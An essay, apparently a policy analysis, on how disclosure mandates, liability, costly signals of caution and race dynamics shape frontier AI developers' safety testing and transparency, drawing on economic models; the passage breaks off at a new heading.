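Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, use the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house. A surveyor could find out, but if the law requires sellers to pass on the surveyor's report, an owner who expects bad news will not hire one. Owners who expect good news will hire one, even when the survey is not worth its cost, because they do not want buyers to mistake them for owners who expect bad news.

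The same happens in the AI example if half the developers think their model has an 80% chance of being safe and the other half think 20%. Testing and publishing the result brings the confident developers 88 on average and the worried ones 52. If customers pay 70 for an untested model, a confident developer tests when k is below 18, and a worried one never does. Once all the confident developers have tested, customers pay only 52 for an untested model, but a worried developer still gains nothing by paying for a test. The models their developers think least likely to be safe therefore go untested, although the prospect of a cheap repair would give worried developers a reason to test.

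Bar-Gill and Porat still found mandatory disclosure better in their basic model, because the extra investigations that voluntary disclosure encourages were wasteful. Voluntary disclosure could be better when investigation costs some sellers more than others, or when a seller can fix the problem before the sale. They also proposed a compromise in which sellers must reveal what they know, but only after the contract is signed. This encourages more investigation than mandatory disclosure before the sale, but less than a voluntary rule. For a frontier model, it would mean publishing some results months after release, which would be too late for anyone the model had already harmed.

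### Three ways to write the rule

A disclosure law's effect on testing depends on whether the law covers only what a developer already knows, requires the developer to find out more, or lets the developer choose how to find out.

California's and New York's deadlines for reporting an incident start only once the developer has evidence of it, so a developer that barely monitors its AI agents will have fewer to report. These rules work best for incidents that a developer cannot avoid noticing, such as a break-in that the victim has announced.

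The EU requires developers to assess systemic risks, so they cannot comply by staying ignorant of them. The weakness of this approach is that regulators have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but need not use a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. Regulators know far more about bicycles and mattresses than about new AI models. Dranove and Jin also cite research suggesting that when firms have to disclose one aspect of quality, they may neglect others. A developer could likewise move staff from exploratory tests to legally required ones.

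California lets large developers choose the tests and thresholds in their safety frameworks. A developer can therefore promise an easy test.

Suppose every safe model passes a lenient test, and so does half of the unsafe ones. Three quarters of all models then pass, and a third of those are unsafe, so a model that passes is worth 80 on average. Customers who know the test is lenient pay 80 for a model that passes and 40 for one that fails. The developer's average is still 70, so it gains nothing from the easy test. But if customers mistake the test for a strict one, they pay 100 for a model that passes, and the developer's average rises to 85. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate. It also found that a public authority could improve buyers' information and reduce wasteful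 testing by raising the standard for a pass.

### Written findings as evidence

A test result can also hurt a developer in court. If a model causes harm, a victim's lawyer can use an internal report of a failed test as good evidence that the developer knew about the danger. Polinsky and Shavell mention lawsuits over what makers of drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco knew and did not disclose. The prospect of such a lawsuit encourages firms to disclose the risks they know about, but it also discourages them from looking for risks.

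Suppose that releasing a model after a failed test adds L to the developer's expected legal costs, compared with releasing it untested. In the voluntary version of the first example, failure is as likely as success, so testing adds L/2 to expected costs, and developers test only if k is below 30 − L/2. If L is 20, the limit falls from 30 to 20. If L is 60, nobody tests. A developer can reduce L by discussing results in meetings instead of writing them down, but then engineers have no record to work from and auditors have nothing to examine. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over a break-in by its agents makes this a practical concern.

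Heavier penalties for silence do not necessarily increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller that owes buyers damages if it withholds an estimate of an asset's value. Increasing the damages, or the chance of being caught, made the seller disclose less often. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller is silent. The result may not carry over to California, where the attorney general sues for penalties and customers receive none of the money.

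Under strict liability, by contrast, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation no longer care how risky the product is, so Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome. The firm still has a reason to test. In the example with a repair costing 20, customers would pay 100 for any model, and the developer would owe 60 whenever it sold an unsafe one. It would expect to keep 70 without testing and 90 − k with testing and repair. It would therefore test whenever k was below 20, whether or not anyone saw the result.

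Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care. Polinsky and Shavell found that firms would then take enough care to avoid paying. Customers would bear the remaining risk, so the choice of disclosure rule would matter again. Courts could remove the advantage of ignorance by treating a failure to run standard tests as negligent. Polinsky and Shavell analyze harm to customers, but if courts also made developers compensate other people they harmed, developers would have a reason to look for dangers that customers ignore, at least when they could afford to pay for the damage.

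### Early warnings and the reporting threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes its own version of the argument that mandates reduce knowledge. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes reporting an incident to the government from the continuing exchange of warnings among companies, researchers and officials, and says that companies will stop exchanging warnings if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The Forum therefore wants mandatory reports limited to clearly defined, serious incidents, with near misses left to voluntary channels. It argues that if the law set the reporting threshold too low, companies would share fewer early warnings and officials would receive too many reports to spot the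 important ones.

The Forum's own channel dates from March 2025, when its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, for use only in safety and security work. The Forum reports that this has led to concrete improvements at member companies but does not describe any.

The testing models support part of this argument. If developers had to report every near miss, those that monitored their systems most carefully would report the most and look the least safe. But the Forum gives no example of a reporting law that reduced the flow of warnings, and its members are the companies that would have to file the reports. California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident already excludes most near misses, so the Forum's objection applies more to possible future laws than to this one.

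Leaving near misses to voluntary channels also has drawbacks. The Forum has tried its arrangement only among its own members and is still exploring how to share information with governments. A warning that reaches six competitors does not help a hospital or a software registry that an AI agent might attack. A company is also likely to withhold the warnings that would embarrass it most. A duty to monitor would address the Forum's concern more directly than a high reporting threshold, because a company could no longer reduce its reports by monitoring less.

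### Ways to make looking safer

Legislators could keep the duty to disclose but try to reduce the penalty for finding something bad, for example by letting developers report in confidence. In the first example, suppose developers must send every result to a regulator but may publish only the good ones. A failure then does no more damage to sales than it would under voluntary disclosure, so developers again test when k is below 30, and the regulator also learns of the failures. This works only if developers can publish good results. If all results stayed secret, customers would pay 70 for every model and no developer would earn back the cost of a test. But under confidential reporting, customers, independent researchers and possible victims do not hear about the failures and have to trust the regulator to act on them. Confidentiality also does little to reassure a developer that expects the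 regulator to block its model.

A safe harbour protects a developer from some legal consequences if it reports a problem promptly. In the example, it would reduce L, the legal cost of having a failed test on file. The Forum asks for clearer legal protections for companies that share information, though it does not specify them. A broad safe harbour could also remove the developer's liability for any harm the problem causes, and with it the reason to fix it. A developer could then report a fault, release the model anyway and leave the victims to bear the loss. A narrower version would let victims sue over the harm and prove their case with other evidence, but not with the report itself, which would still make it harder for them to win.

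Whistleblower protection makes it harder to hide results. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information it should have disclosed, and employees are an obvious source of that evidence. In California, they can also report that a large developer has skipped a test it promised in its framework. But employees can reveal only what somebody in the company knows. A developer that fears leaks may restrict results to a few people or avoid sensitive tests altogether, so protecting whistleblowers could discourage the same investigations that a disclosure mandate discourages.

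Without a duty to test, letting outside auditors check which tests a developer ran might reduce testing. Polinsky and Shavell point out that firms that have not tested would like to prove it, so that customers do not suspect them of hiding a failure. If an auditor could certify in the first example that a model was untested, customers would pay 70 for it and the developer would have no reason to test. Audits make bad results harder to hide, but they can also let developers skip testing without arousing suspicion. With a duty to test, the auditor's main job is to catch developers that skipped a test or chose an easy one.

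Whether auditors would do that job well depends partly on who pays them. Dranove and Jin describe how bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which gives the agencies a reason to rate generously. They also cite evidence that garages inspecting cars for smog may pass cars that should fail, because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. Many local motor vehicle departments check the garages by anonymously sending them test cars. Illinois will let developers hire their own auditors, so those auditors will have the same conflict of interest. A state agency could run a similar check by giving auditors a model with a known fault and seeing whether they find it.

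## Theory: when restraint can signal a concern for safety

A developer cannot prove that it cares about safety the way it can prove a test score, so regulators, employees and the public have to infer its concern from its conduct. Most conduct that looks cautious also has a commercial explanation. A developer may delay a model because the model's safeguards are unfinished, or because the company lacks the chips to serve customers. Restricting a model to a few companies keeps it away from criminals, but can also make it seem exclusive. A developer that frankly describes a dangerous ability in a system card warns the public, but also advertises that ability to buyers.

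Economists call this an identification problem, because the same observation fits more than one explanation. For example, the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public on cybersecurity grounds. *AI's Brokenomics*, from Where's Your Ed At, instead dismisses the company's warnings as a way to sell models.

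### Cheap talk

The easiest way for a developer to show concern for safety is to announce it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what economists call cheap talk, messages that require no sacrifice from the sender and that nobody can check. They found that such messages can carry some information, but less as the interests of the sender and receiver diverge.

Suppose a model's danger can be anything from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and only the developer knows it. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger, while the developer wants them 10 points looser. The regulator can trust a rough report but not an exact figure, which the developer would always understate. If developers report "high" above 70 and "low" below it, the regulator sets the strictness at 85 or 35, the middle of each range. A developer whose model has a danger of exactly 70 wants a strictness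 of 60, which is equally far from both, so every developer above 70 prefers to report "high" and every developer below it prefers "low". If developers want the rules at least 25 points looser, the regulator can't trust even a rough report and sets the strictness at 50 whatever they say.

Statements about motives are even less informative. A developer that cares only about profit and one that really is cautious both want people to believe they are cautious, so both make the same statement. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, reaches the same conclusion about published ethical principles. Outsiders cannot observe intentions, so they cannot tell a company that means its principles from one that only wants to please customers and regulators.

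A specific promise is better because people can see whether the developer keeps it, but the developer may lose little by breaking it. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document similar to a system card, apparently breaking its promises to governments. On 2 April a spokesperson described the card as "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published it. OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research product weeks after the release.

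### When a delay reveals a motive

Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can reveal information that a statement cannot, using education as his example. If studying is easier for more able workers, they will study for longer, and employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

A delay can work the same way. Suppose a commercial developer cares only about profit, and a cautious one also cares about the harm its model might do. Either developer gains R from being believed cautious, through gentler regulation, easier recruitment or more trust from customers. Each week of delay leaves the commercial developer worse off by a and the cautious one by b. Both lose sales, but the cautious developer also values the extra week of testing, so b is less than a.

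A delay of t weeks costs the commercial developer at, so it will not copy the delay if at is more than R. The cautious developer is willing to wait as long as bt is less than R. The delay therefore separates the two if

R/a < t < R/b.

If R is $120 million, a is $10 million per week and b is $5 million per week, the delay must last between 12 and 24 weeks. At 18 weeks, a commercial developer would pay $180 million for a reputation worth $120 million, while a cautious one would pay $90 million and come out $30 million ahead.

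Shorter delays are weaker evidence of caution. Suppose half of all developers are cautious, and a developer that delays gets credit in proportion to the chance that it is one of them. Copying an eight-week delay costs a commercial developer $80 million. If none copied it, the credit would be the full $120 million, so some copy it, and the credit falls as more of them do. It reaches $80 million when half of the commercial developers are delaying, at which point two-thirds of the developers that delay are cautious. If the delay is six weeks or less, every commercial developer copies it and the audience learns nothing from it, an outcome economists call pooling.

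### When waiting is cheap

Suppose a shortage of computing power leaves the commercial developer unable to serve many customers. A week's delay then costs it only $2 million in lost sales, so it would copy any delay of up to 60 weeks. A cautious developer with plenty of chips still loses $5 million a week and would wait at most 24 weeks for the sake of its reputation, so a delay no longer shows which developer is cautious. If the cautious developer were also short of chips, waiting would cost it less, but it would have to hold its model back for more than 60 weeks to distinguish itself.

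Outsiders who do not know about the shortage will be too confident that a developer that delays is cautious. Suppose again that half of developers are cautious, and that two in five of the commercial ones are short of chips. After a 13-week delay, outsiders who assume that every commercial developer loses $10 million a week will be certain that the developer is cautious. The actual chance that it is cautious is 71%, because the commercial developers with too few chips have also waited. The figures on computing power that Charnock and colleagues discuss would help outsiders interpret a delay, though a developer may not want rivals to know that it is short of chips.

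A high cost alone does not make a delay evidence of caution. If each week of delay costs both developers $10 million, both are willing to wait up to 12 weeks but no longer, so observers still cannot tell them apart. A delay is evidence of caution only if it would have cost a developer with other motives more than that developer stood to gain from it.

Withholding a model can also bring in money. If it leads people to conclude that the model is extraordinarily powerful, and this adds $60 million to later sales, a commercial developer will wait up to 18 weeks instead of 12. The developer may also keep using the model internally. A company that gains more from internal use than from selling access would withhold the model even if it cared nothing about safety.

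### OpenAI's system card and Anthropic's delay

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to keep its word. This is looser than Spence's idea, because insincere developers can still make such a promise if they expect to gain more from making it than they will lose by breaking it.

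The brief divides signals into four kinds, following *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), a study of how states convince each other that they are serious. The classification depends on when the sender takes a loss and whether its later conduct changes the size of that loss. The AI examples in the table come from CSET.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example in AI |
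|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | Now | None | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | Now | It can offset the cost over time | Investing in models whose workings people can understand |

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people found signals with each of the four kinds of cost. All four made signals more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The experiments measured what people believed, not whether the sender was sincere.

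Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two companies' decisions and argued that an unintended signal can drown out a deliberate one. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers interested in the model's risks received it well. But the card did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI cared about safety, because the company had launched ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a modest research preview, built on a model already in wide use. Its success alarmed competitors, and Google created a fast track through its internal safety and ethics reviews.

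Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the brief's conclusion that Anthropic was showing it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". Imbrie and his co-authors classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not recover by keeping its word.

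The size of that loss does not show why Anthropic waited, because a company decides based on the loss it expects, and before ChatGPT few people knew how much a chatbot could earn. If even OpenAI expected a quiet launch, a purely commercial company might have expected to lose little by waiting. The timing of Claude's release is also ambiguous. A company that waits to avoid starting a race has less reason to wait once a rival has started one, but a company that waits to see whether there is a market would also release its product then.

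Toner was on OpenAI's board when she praised its rival. The Decoder reports that the brief's criticism of OpenAI led to a confrontation with Sam Altman, its chief executive, who then allegedly tried to have her removed. Her position makes it hard to dismiss the brief as advertising for her own company, but evidence of what Anthropic expected to lose is still missing.

### When a developer's motives change

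A signal from 2022 may also be out of date. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that models of signalling usually assume a sender's motives are fixed, whereas a government's motives can change when it gets new leaders or its leaders change their minds. A company's motives can change for the same reasons, and also when it takes on new investors or faces new competitors.

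In the example, suppose people think there is a 40% chance that a cautious developer will become commercial before its next important decision. Being believed cautious today is then worth only 60% as much, or $72 million, because caution today is a less reliable guide to later behavior. A delay of just over seven weeks is enough to separate the two types, so the signal costs less to send.

Patell and Guest also worry that power may increase the gain from feigning restraint. An aggressive state might behave well for years if it expected to gain enough by eventually breaking its word. A developer might likewise accept a long delay if a reputation for caution would later help it avoid strict regulation of a far more profitable model. If that reputation were worth $600 million instead of $120 million, a delay would have to last at least 60 weeks to exclude commercial developers.

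*Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI of contrasts between AI companies' words and deeds, includes a possible case of changed motives. It compares a statement that Anthropic would not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities with the company's later claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The contrast is consistent with either an insincere promise or a sincere one that the company abandoned as competition increased. Anyone who had relied on the promise would be equally disappointed in both cases.

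### Signals that are hard to fake

Some signals work because an impostor cannot produce them. Rosenstock compares two examples from biology. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, which shows that it would be hard to catch. A slow gazelle cannot do this. Poisonous frogs have bright colours that warn predators away, but some harmless frogs have them too, and each imitator makes the warning less reliable. In Rosenstock's view, a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it have the same effect on incentives, because both discourage senders that lack the quality being signalled.

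An ethics statement is easy to fake because any company can publish one. Letting a capable outsider attack the model's safeguards is harder to fake, provided that the outsider chooses the tests and publishes the results. Agreeing to be tested reveals less than the results do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their internal models, so their willingness to take part does not distinguish them, though differences in what METR found might. Even a good result would show only that the safeguards work, not that the developer cares about safety, since it might have built them because it fears lawsuits.

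Rosenstock also warns that rewarding a signal can make it unreliable. Once customers or regulators reward a high score on a safety benchmark, developers have a reason to train for the benchmark instead of for safety. Using several measures and changing them from time to time makes this harder. The argument is theoretical, and Rosenstock does not test how AI companies respond.

### What a mandate does to voluntary signals

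If the law requires every developer to publish a safety framework, publishing one no longer shows that a developer is unusually careful. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explained a similar effect in 2006. People do good deeds partly so that others will think well of them. When people are paid for a good deed, observers can no longer tell whether they acted from generosity or greed, so people may do less of it.

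Suppose a frank system card costs a cautious developer $40 million and a commercial one, which has worse results to reveal, $130 million. Credit for caution is still worth $120 million, and half of developers are cautious. If publication is voluntary, only the cautious developers publish, and each is $80 million better off. If publication is mandatory, both types publish and each gets the average credit of $60 million. The cautious developer's gain shrinks to $20 million, while the commercial one is $70 million worse off. Outsiders can no longer tell the developers apart by whether they publish, but they now have a system card for every model, which is more useful to someone deciding whether a particular model is safe to use.

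Developers can still earn credit by doing more than the law requires. Inviting outsiders into risk assessments is voluntary in California, so it can distinguish one company from another. Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor from 2028, and doing so will then no longer earn them credit. To stand out there, a developer would have to give its auditor more access than the law demands or publish the whole report.

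A mandate can also strengthen signals. When all developers report on the same subjects, readers can compare them and notice what one has left out. A penalty for false statements makes lying expensive but costs honest developers little, and a signal needs that difference in cost to separate the two types. But the penalty has to be large enough. Suppose a developer falsely claims to have run a demanding test and gains credit worth $120 million unless it is caught, in which case it loses the credit and pays a fine. With a fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, lying pays unless the chance of discovery is above 99%. With a fine of $300 million, the European maximum for a company with $10 billion in revenue, a 29% chance of discovery is enough to deter the lie.

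### Selective disclosure under threat of exposure

Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell published a model of greenwashing in 2011. In it, a company may publish its environmental successes and hide its failures, and an activist group may investigate and punish it for the omission. Companies with middling records are the most likely to publish selectively, and under some conditions the threat of punishment makes a company publish less.

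Suppose an AI model has passed one safety test and failed another. The developer can sell it for 40 if it publishes both results, for 50 if it publishes neither, because customers think it may not have tested, and for 70 if it publishes only the pass. If it publishes only the pass and a watchdog discovers the failure, it loses 60. The developer therefore does best by publishing only the pass if the chance of discovery is below one in three, and by publishing nothing if the chance is higher. It never publishes both results, whatever the chance of discovery, because it can always earn more by publishing neither.

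So exposing a selective system card may lead the company to write a shorter one next time. The threat of exposure works better when customers know which tests the developer ran, because staying silent is then unattractive too. If customers would pay less than 40 for a silent developer's model, the developer would publish both results once the watchdog was likely enough to catch selective disclosure. Lyon and Maxwell suggested that governments encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which make it harder to claim ignorance. A safety framework that names the tests has a similar effect.

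### Observations that help to separate the motives

An action helps distinguish cautious developers from commercial ones if one kind is more likely to take it than the other. If 80% of cautious developers and 40% of commercial ones would take it, an observer who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either kind should raise the probability that it is cautious from 50% to about 67% after seeing the action. Several such observations together can be persuasive, although most real companies have both motives to some degree.

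Lobbying can be hard to interpret as evidence of a company's concern for safety. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, criticized OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. A company might oppose an audit bill because the bill is badly written. But OpenAI could later withdraw a voluntary policy, and a cautious company should also want a law that stops its rivals from undercutting it.

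These observations would favour caution as the motive:

- The developer delayed a finished product when it had enough chips to serve customers. A delay that ends when new data centres open is more likely to be commercial.
- It announced beforehand which test results would allow a release, and then kept to them. A release date that follows a funding round or a sales target points the other way.
- It restricted its own use of the model as well as its customers' use.
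- It published failures that do nothing to advertise the model's power, such as a broken safeguard or an accident that no outsider had noticed.
- It gave early access to the people most exposed to the danger, including those who could pay little, and not mainly to its largest customers.
- It supported binding rules that would have cost it money, or proposed an alternative that was just as strict.
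- It gave its safety staff the resources it had promised them. Fortune (2024) reports that Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling highly intelligent AI, resigned because he had concluded that the company would not do so.

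## Theory: how competitors respond to disclosure

Other developers read a company's disclosures as closely as its customers and regulators do. They can learn what methods the company used, how far ahead it is, and how careful it is being. Each of these gives them a different reason to change their plans.

A competitor that learns a method can copy it. Copying a cheap way to monitor AI agents makes the competitor's models safer, while copying a faster way to train models lets it catch up in the race. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition between states, describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology.

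News of a lead can make a competitor give up or make it hurry. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite four months later. A competitor that learns of a company's precautions may feel free to slow down too, or may see a chance to overtake. Most of the formal work is about leads.

### A race between two teams

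*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

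A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows any capabilities, even its own. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a one-point risk of disaster in the half of races that the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

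If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half its capability. Weak teams choose low safety because they will probably lose otherwise. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and a third of races end in disaster.

If both capabilities are public, the weaker team has nothing to lose and drops all its precautions. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 1 or more it can be completely safe, but with a lead of 0.1 its safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Averaged across all possible pairs of teams, the risk is 42%.

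Publicity therefore lowers the risk in some races and raises it in others. Teams with capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 run a 5% risk if they do not know how close they are, and a 90% risk if they do. Teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2 run a 40% risk if they do not know the gap between them, and no risk if the leader knows it is well ahead.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for other cases:

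| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capability matters much more than cutting corners, as in the second row, publicity multiplies the risk. A team that knows only its own capability is seldom weak enough to take chances, but two strong teams may take them if they can see that they are close together. When there is less enmity, as in the third row, publicity makes the race safer. A laggard that values its rival's success half as much as its own would often rather let a careful rival win than win recklessly itself, so the leader needs a smaller lead to be safe.

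With five teams, it hardly matters how much they know about each other, because having that many competitors makes the race dangerous either way. There are at least four frontier developers.

### When luck decides the race

In that model the highest score always wins, so two close teams gain a great deal from cutting a small corner. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. A team whose score is higher by d wins with probability

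1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above about 6. In a less decisive race, a competitor with a narrow lead gains little by dropping its precautions, so knowing that a rival is close does less harm. Knowing that the gap is wide still reassures the leader and discourages the laggard.

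Whether publishing capabilities makes a race more dangerous therefore depends on three assumptions:

- **Decisiveness.** Publicity does most harm when a small lead almost guarantees victory.
- **Enmity.** It does more harm when each team would hate to see the other win.
- **The importance of capability.** In the earlier model with an enmity of 1, public and private information are equally dangerous if the maximum capability is 1 or less, and publicity is worse above that.

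Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which the loser's tests could cause a disaster. This possibility raised the risk regardless of what the teams knew, because each team bore a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of races between states, the effect of a larger lead depends on how hostile the laggard is. A moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But when enmity is high, a wider gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the study.

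The frontier AI race does not look very decisive at the moment, since several developers sell similar models and the lead changes hands. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, points out that AI may be a perpetual race and that companies which enter a market late often do better than the pioneers. On that view, publishing capabilities would do little harm. The race would become more decisive if developers came to believe that the first to automate AI research would stay ahead for good. Physicists in several countries published results on nuclear fission until about 1940, when a bomb began to look feasible and American scientists started to conceal their work.

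False claims about capability can be worse than either secrecy or openness. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed that it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the build-up. They chose their historical cases to illustrate their theoretical model, so the cases do not test it. Still, an AI company that exaggerates what an unreleased model can do could alarm its competitors in the same way.

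### Publishing precautions instead of capabilities

If developers cut corners when they learn that a rival is close, they might also slow down when they learn that a rival is careful, since each may be rushing only because it expects the others to. Askell and colleagues think many AI companies would prefer to develop their systems more responsibly but fear falling behind, which makes safety a collective action problem.

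Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both test carefully and 4 if both rush. If only one is careful, it earns nothing and the other earns 8. Both earn the most when both are careful, but being careful is the better choice only if the other developer is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If each puts that chance at 50%, both will rush. If they could prove to each other that they were testing carefully, neither would rush.

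If a developer that rushes past a careful one earns 12 instead of 8, rushing is the better choice whatever the other developer does, and a competitor that sees proof of careful testing learns only that it can win by rushing. So publishing precautions slows a race only when developers would rather share a safe market than beat a careful rival to it. According to Askell and colleagues, cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating, and suffer if everyone cheats.

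The race model supports the claim less well. Suppose enmity is 1, which means that each team cares only about winning safely itself. If the leader has a lead of 0.3 and publicly commits to a safety level of 0.8, its rival can win with a safety level just under 0.5. The risk of disaster falls from 70% to about 50%, which is better for everybody else, but the leader loses the race, so it would not make the commitment voluntarily.

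Disclosing precautions can also reveal capabilities. When each team in the two-team example knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability, so a team that publishes a safety level of 0.9 reveals a capability of 1.8. Similarly, a real developer that announces six months of extra testing suggests that it is far enough ahead to wait. An honest report that a company skipped its tests also gives competitors more reason to skip theirs.

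### Information that benefits other companies

Disclosure by one company can also reveal information about its competitors. *Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) models companies whose disclosures help investors value other companies. For example, investors often price an initial public offering by looking at similar companies that already trade, according to *Corporate disclosure*, Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the paper. The companies that disclosed the information earn nothing from this, so they disclose too little.

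Suppose each of five AI developers can publish a thorough report on how its agents fail. A developer that publishes loses 10 in staff time and awkward questions, and gains 6 in trust from its own investors. Its report is also worth 2 to each of the other four, whose investors learn about dangers common to all such agents. The total benefit of one report is 14, but no developer will lose 10 to gain 6. If all five published, each would gain 14 and be 4 better off after subtracting the 10.

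A law could require all five developers to publish, but if a report cost 16, that law would leave each of them 2 worse off. Admati and Pfleiderer found that minimum disclosure standards and subsidies each improve welfare only sometimes. In the Stanford account, they doubt that a uniform rule across industries or countries would work, because small changes in costs, or in how similar companies are, can greatly change how much each should disclose.

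In *Equilibrium voluntary disclosures, asset pricing, and information transfers*, Dye and Hughes (2018) modeled investors who trade several companies' shares and found that one company's silence also affects its competitors. If one AI developer says nothing about a type of accident that any developer could have, investors may become warier of them all. Disclosure can also hurt competitors, because a developer that reveals a flaw common to all models may reduce the others' sales. They may therefore prefer that it keep quiet.

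### Voluntary promises backed by penalties

Developers might solve these problems by agreement. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates a population of developers that meet in pairs to race for a prize. Taking precautions costs money and slows a developer down. A developer that skips them moves s times as fast but risks a disaster in which it loses everything. The developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

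When the prize is large and the race is short, the outcome depends on the risk from carelessness. If that risk is below 1 − 1/s, where s is a careless developer's speed relative to a careful one's, developers take it and are better off as a group. If it is above 1 − 1/(3s), developers choose caution without intervention. Between these thresholds, developers rush even though they would be better off if all were careful. When s is 1.5, this range runs from a 33% risk to a 78% risk.

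Punishing every careless developer improves safety in the middle range but can suppress risk-taking that would benefit the group. Han and colleagues therefore modelled a scheme in which developers could promise each other to be careful, and only those that broke the promise were punished. Developers that refused to promise could take risks unpunished. The scheme kept most of the beneficial risk-taking and produced more caution in the middle range.

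The promises held for two reasons. First, the most successful promise-keepers in the riskier races were careful only with partners that had also promised, so a developer gained little by refusing to promise. Second, the punishment was severe. In the main example, it cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half a careful developer's speed. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promised and then cheated. An outside institution could do the punishing instead, with similar results.

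The simulation also assumes that a developer's partner, or the institution, can see whether the developer kept its commitment. In practice, someone would have to disclose or audit the developer's conduct. Real commitments have also been much weaker than the simulated ones. The White House and Seoul commitments had no legal force, and California's fine for breaking a safety framework would hardly slow a large developer.

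"Beneficial" risk-taking in this model means beneficial to the developers. The simulation counts only their earnings, not harm to other people, so a 30% chance of disaster can look worthwhile. Including that harm would shrink the range of conditions in which careless development counts as beneficial, and therefore the advantage of letting developers opt out.

### Why a developer might want a mandate

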